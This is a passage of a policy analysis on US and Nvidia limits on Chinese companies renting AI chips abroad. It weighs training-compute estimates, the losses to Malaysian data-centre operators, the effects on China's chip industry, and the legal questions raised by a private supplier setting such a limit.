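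The evidence for this is fairly strong. About a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted for China in April was abroad, and Moonshot reportedly relied on overseas Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. One advantage of rented chips for the US is that it can cut off access to them later, though it can't take back the models that Chinese companies have already trained.

These critics also have a good case against the 49% figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter, pre-training such a model on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If each B200 does 900 trillion useful operations a second, also an assumption, the run would take this long:

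| B200s rented to one Chinese developer | Where the number comes from | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 24,500 | 49% of an operator with 50,000 chips | 10 days |
| 4,900 | 49% of an operator with 10,000 chips | 7 weeks |
| 333 | Most the US rule allows without a licence | 2 years |

Real projects take longer, because developers also run experiments, lose time to faults and train the model further after pre-training. Even so, a developer could pre-train a leading Chinese model at one medium-sized operator that complied with Nvidia's limit. The limit might have reduced the number of such projects or made it harder to find operators for them, but it could not have prevented them altogether.

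A better objection to tighter controls is that the US has been inconsistent. It has licensed sales of H200s to China, and the Institute for Security and Technology says these sales give Chinese developers high-end chips they would not otherwise have. A Chinese company with 5,000 licensed H200s could do at home some of what the November rule prevents it from doing abroad. Supporters of controls can answer that the H200 sales were the mistake, and many want to stop those too.

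Chinese companies may also find ways round the new threshold. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the 2022 to 2024 controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that BIS relied too much on limiting the speed of links between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed, or sell chips with a setting that customers could change later. BIS also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Meituan has since trained a whole model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Restricting rentals will therefore probably make training slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but won't stop it.

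Another objection is that the restrictions could also hurt the US. Before the November rule, the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, argued in *AI Export Controls* that bills to restrict remote access would probably also limit American AI development. Oracle could lose money if it cannot go ahead with its $7 billion deal with Tencent. But chips were scarce in 2026, so American developers may be able to rent some of those that Chinese companies give up.

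### Do operators and host countries pay for someone else's dispute?

Malaysia offered land, electricity and permits, and its operators served customers that US law allowed them to serve. The US government changed the rules after the operators had borrowed money and put up their buildings. If a Chinese tenant leaves, a landlord in Johor and its bank bear the loss, and neither the US nor China compensates them.

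The amount at stake is harder to establish. Malaysia's 123.5 billion ringgit is approved investment, which companies may spend over many years or not at all, and it includes projects for customers from every country. Anwar's tens of thousands of workers seem to include people who make chips, not only those in data centres. The data-centre jobs at risk may be mostly in construction, because a finished centre needs few staff. The stalled financing is probably the best evidence of real harm, but DayOne's experience shows that investors had other worries about data centres in October, before news of either restriction.

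American supporters of controls might reply that host countries share some of the blame. Their data centres grew so quickly partly because Chinese companies could not buy the same chips at home, so a large part of the boom always depended on a gap in US law. Investors could also see the risk, since the House had passed its bill on 12 January and the US government was openly looking at these rentals by the summer, although anyone who signed a ten-year lease in 2024 had less warning.

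Nvidia's limit reportedly spared existing leases, so it would have been easier on the host countries than the rule is. The rule also affects chip deliveries to Malaysian companies with no Chinese customers. Those companies have the best grounds for complaint, because the rule harms them even though they earned nothing from the trade that BIS wants to stop.

### Do restrictions speed up China's own chip industry?

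Critics of controls warn that every restriction creates customers for Huawei. After the November rule, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Critics argue that chipmakers can use this money to hire more engineers and build more factories, while Chinese developers will find faults in the chips and write better software for them. In a few years, they argue, the US will have lost China as a customer and will have to compete with it.

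The argument's weak point is its assumption that Chinese chipmakers lack customers. Huawei could not meet demand even before the rule, so more orders will not quickly produce more chips. The orders should help over a longer period, especially with software, where chipmakers mainly lack experience rather than machinery.

CSIS recalls a warning from September 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, despite US efforts to keep Chinese chipmakers from reaching that level. But analysts had already found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in July 2022, three months before the first AI chip controls, so the phone is weak evidence that the controls caused the progress.

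Supporters of controls reply that China would try to replace American chips anyway. The Chinese government's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia and its slow approval of H200 imports support this view. The rule may still speed up a change that was already happening. The three companies' final budgets for 2027 will be better evidence than their plans.

### Should a private supplier set such a limit?

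Nvidia could act much faster than Congress, which had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS had been trying for 15 years to explain how export controls apply to cloud computing. Nvidia only had to tell its sales staff what to say, and it could reach customers worldwide and change the limit if the limit did not work.

Nvidia had a financial interest in where it set the limit, because it profits from Chinese rentals. A government might also choose a lenient limit, but voters and courts can hold it responsible, while Nvidia answers mainly to its shareholders. Nvidia's instruction also applied in countries such as Norway, whose governments had no say in it, although they had no say in the US rule either.

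Mao Ning pointed to real weaknesses in the limit when she called for transparency and equal treatment, even if her government had its own reasons for raising them. Nvidia reportedly published no definition, deadline or procedure for exceptions. An operator that believed Nvidia had counted its customers wrongly could complain to its sales contact, but that person worked for Nvidia. If the operator's chips then arrived late, it would have trouble proving that the limit was the reason.

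The US government did not consult the public before issuing its rule either. Commerce used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Agencies often do this in emergencies, but work on the rule had begun by August (The Information, *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*). A practical argument for giving little warning was that a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign leases for overseas chips. They tried to reserve such chips in November merely because they feared a new law.

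**Competition law** may not restrict Nvidia much. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may generally choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, unless it is trying to create or keep a monopoly. The 49% limit doesn't obviously protect Nvidia from competitors, and it gave operators with many Chinese customers a reason to buy from AMD.

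Nvidia would face more legal risk if it enforced the limit against some operators but not against those it supports financially. European law, for example, can forbid a dominant company from treating similar customers differently without a good reason. Before 19 November, Nvidia could not have said that US law required the limit. Because the instruction was oral, an operator would also find it hard to learn whether its competitors had received the same terms.

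The US Department of Justice has opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to a photo caption in Johnson's article, but the caption gives no details of the investigation. China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia supply the Chinese market on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law. It is doubtful whether the 2020 condition protects a Chinese company that rents chips from a cloud provider in Singapore, because Nvidia sells those chips to the provider, outside China.
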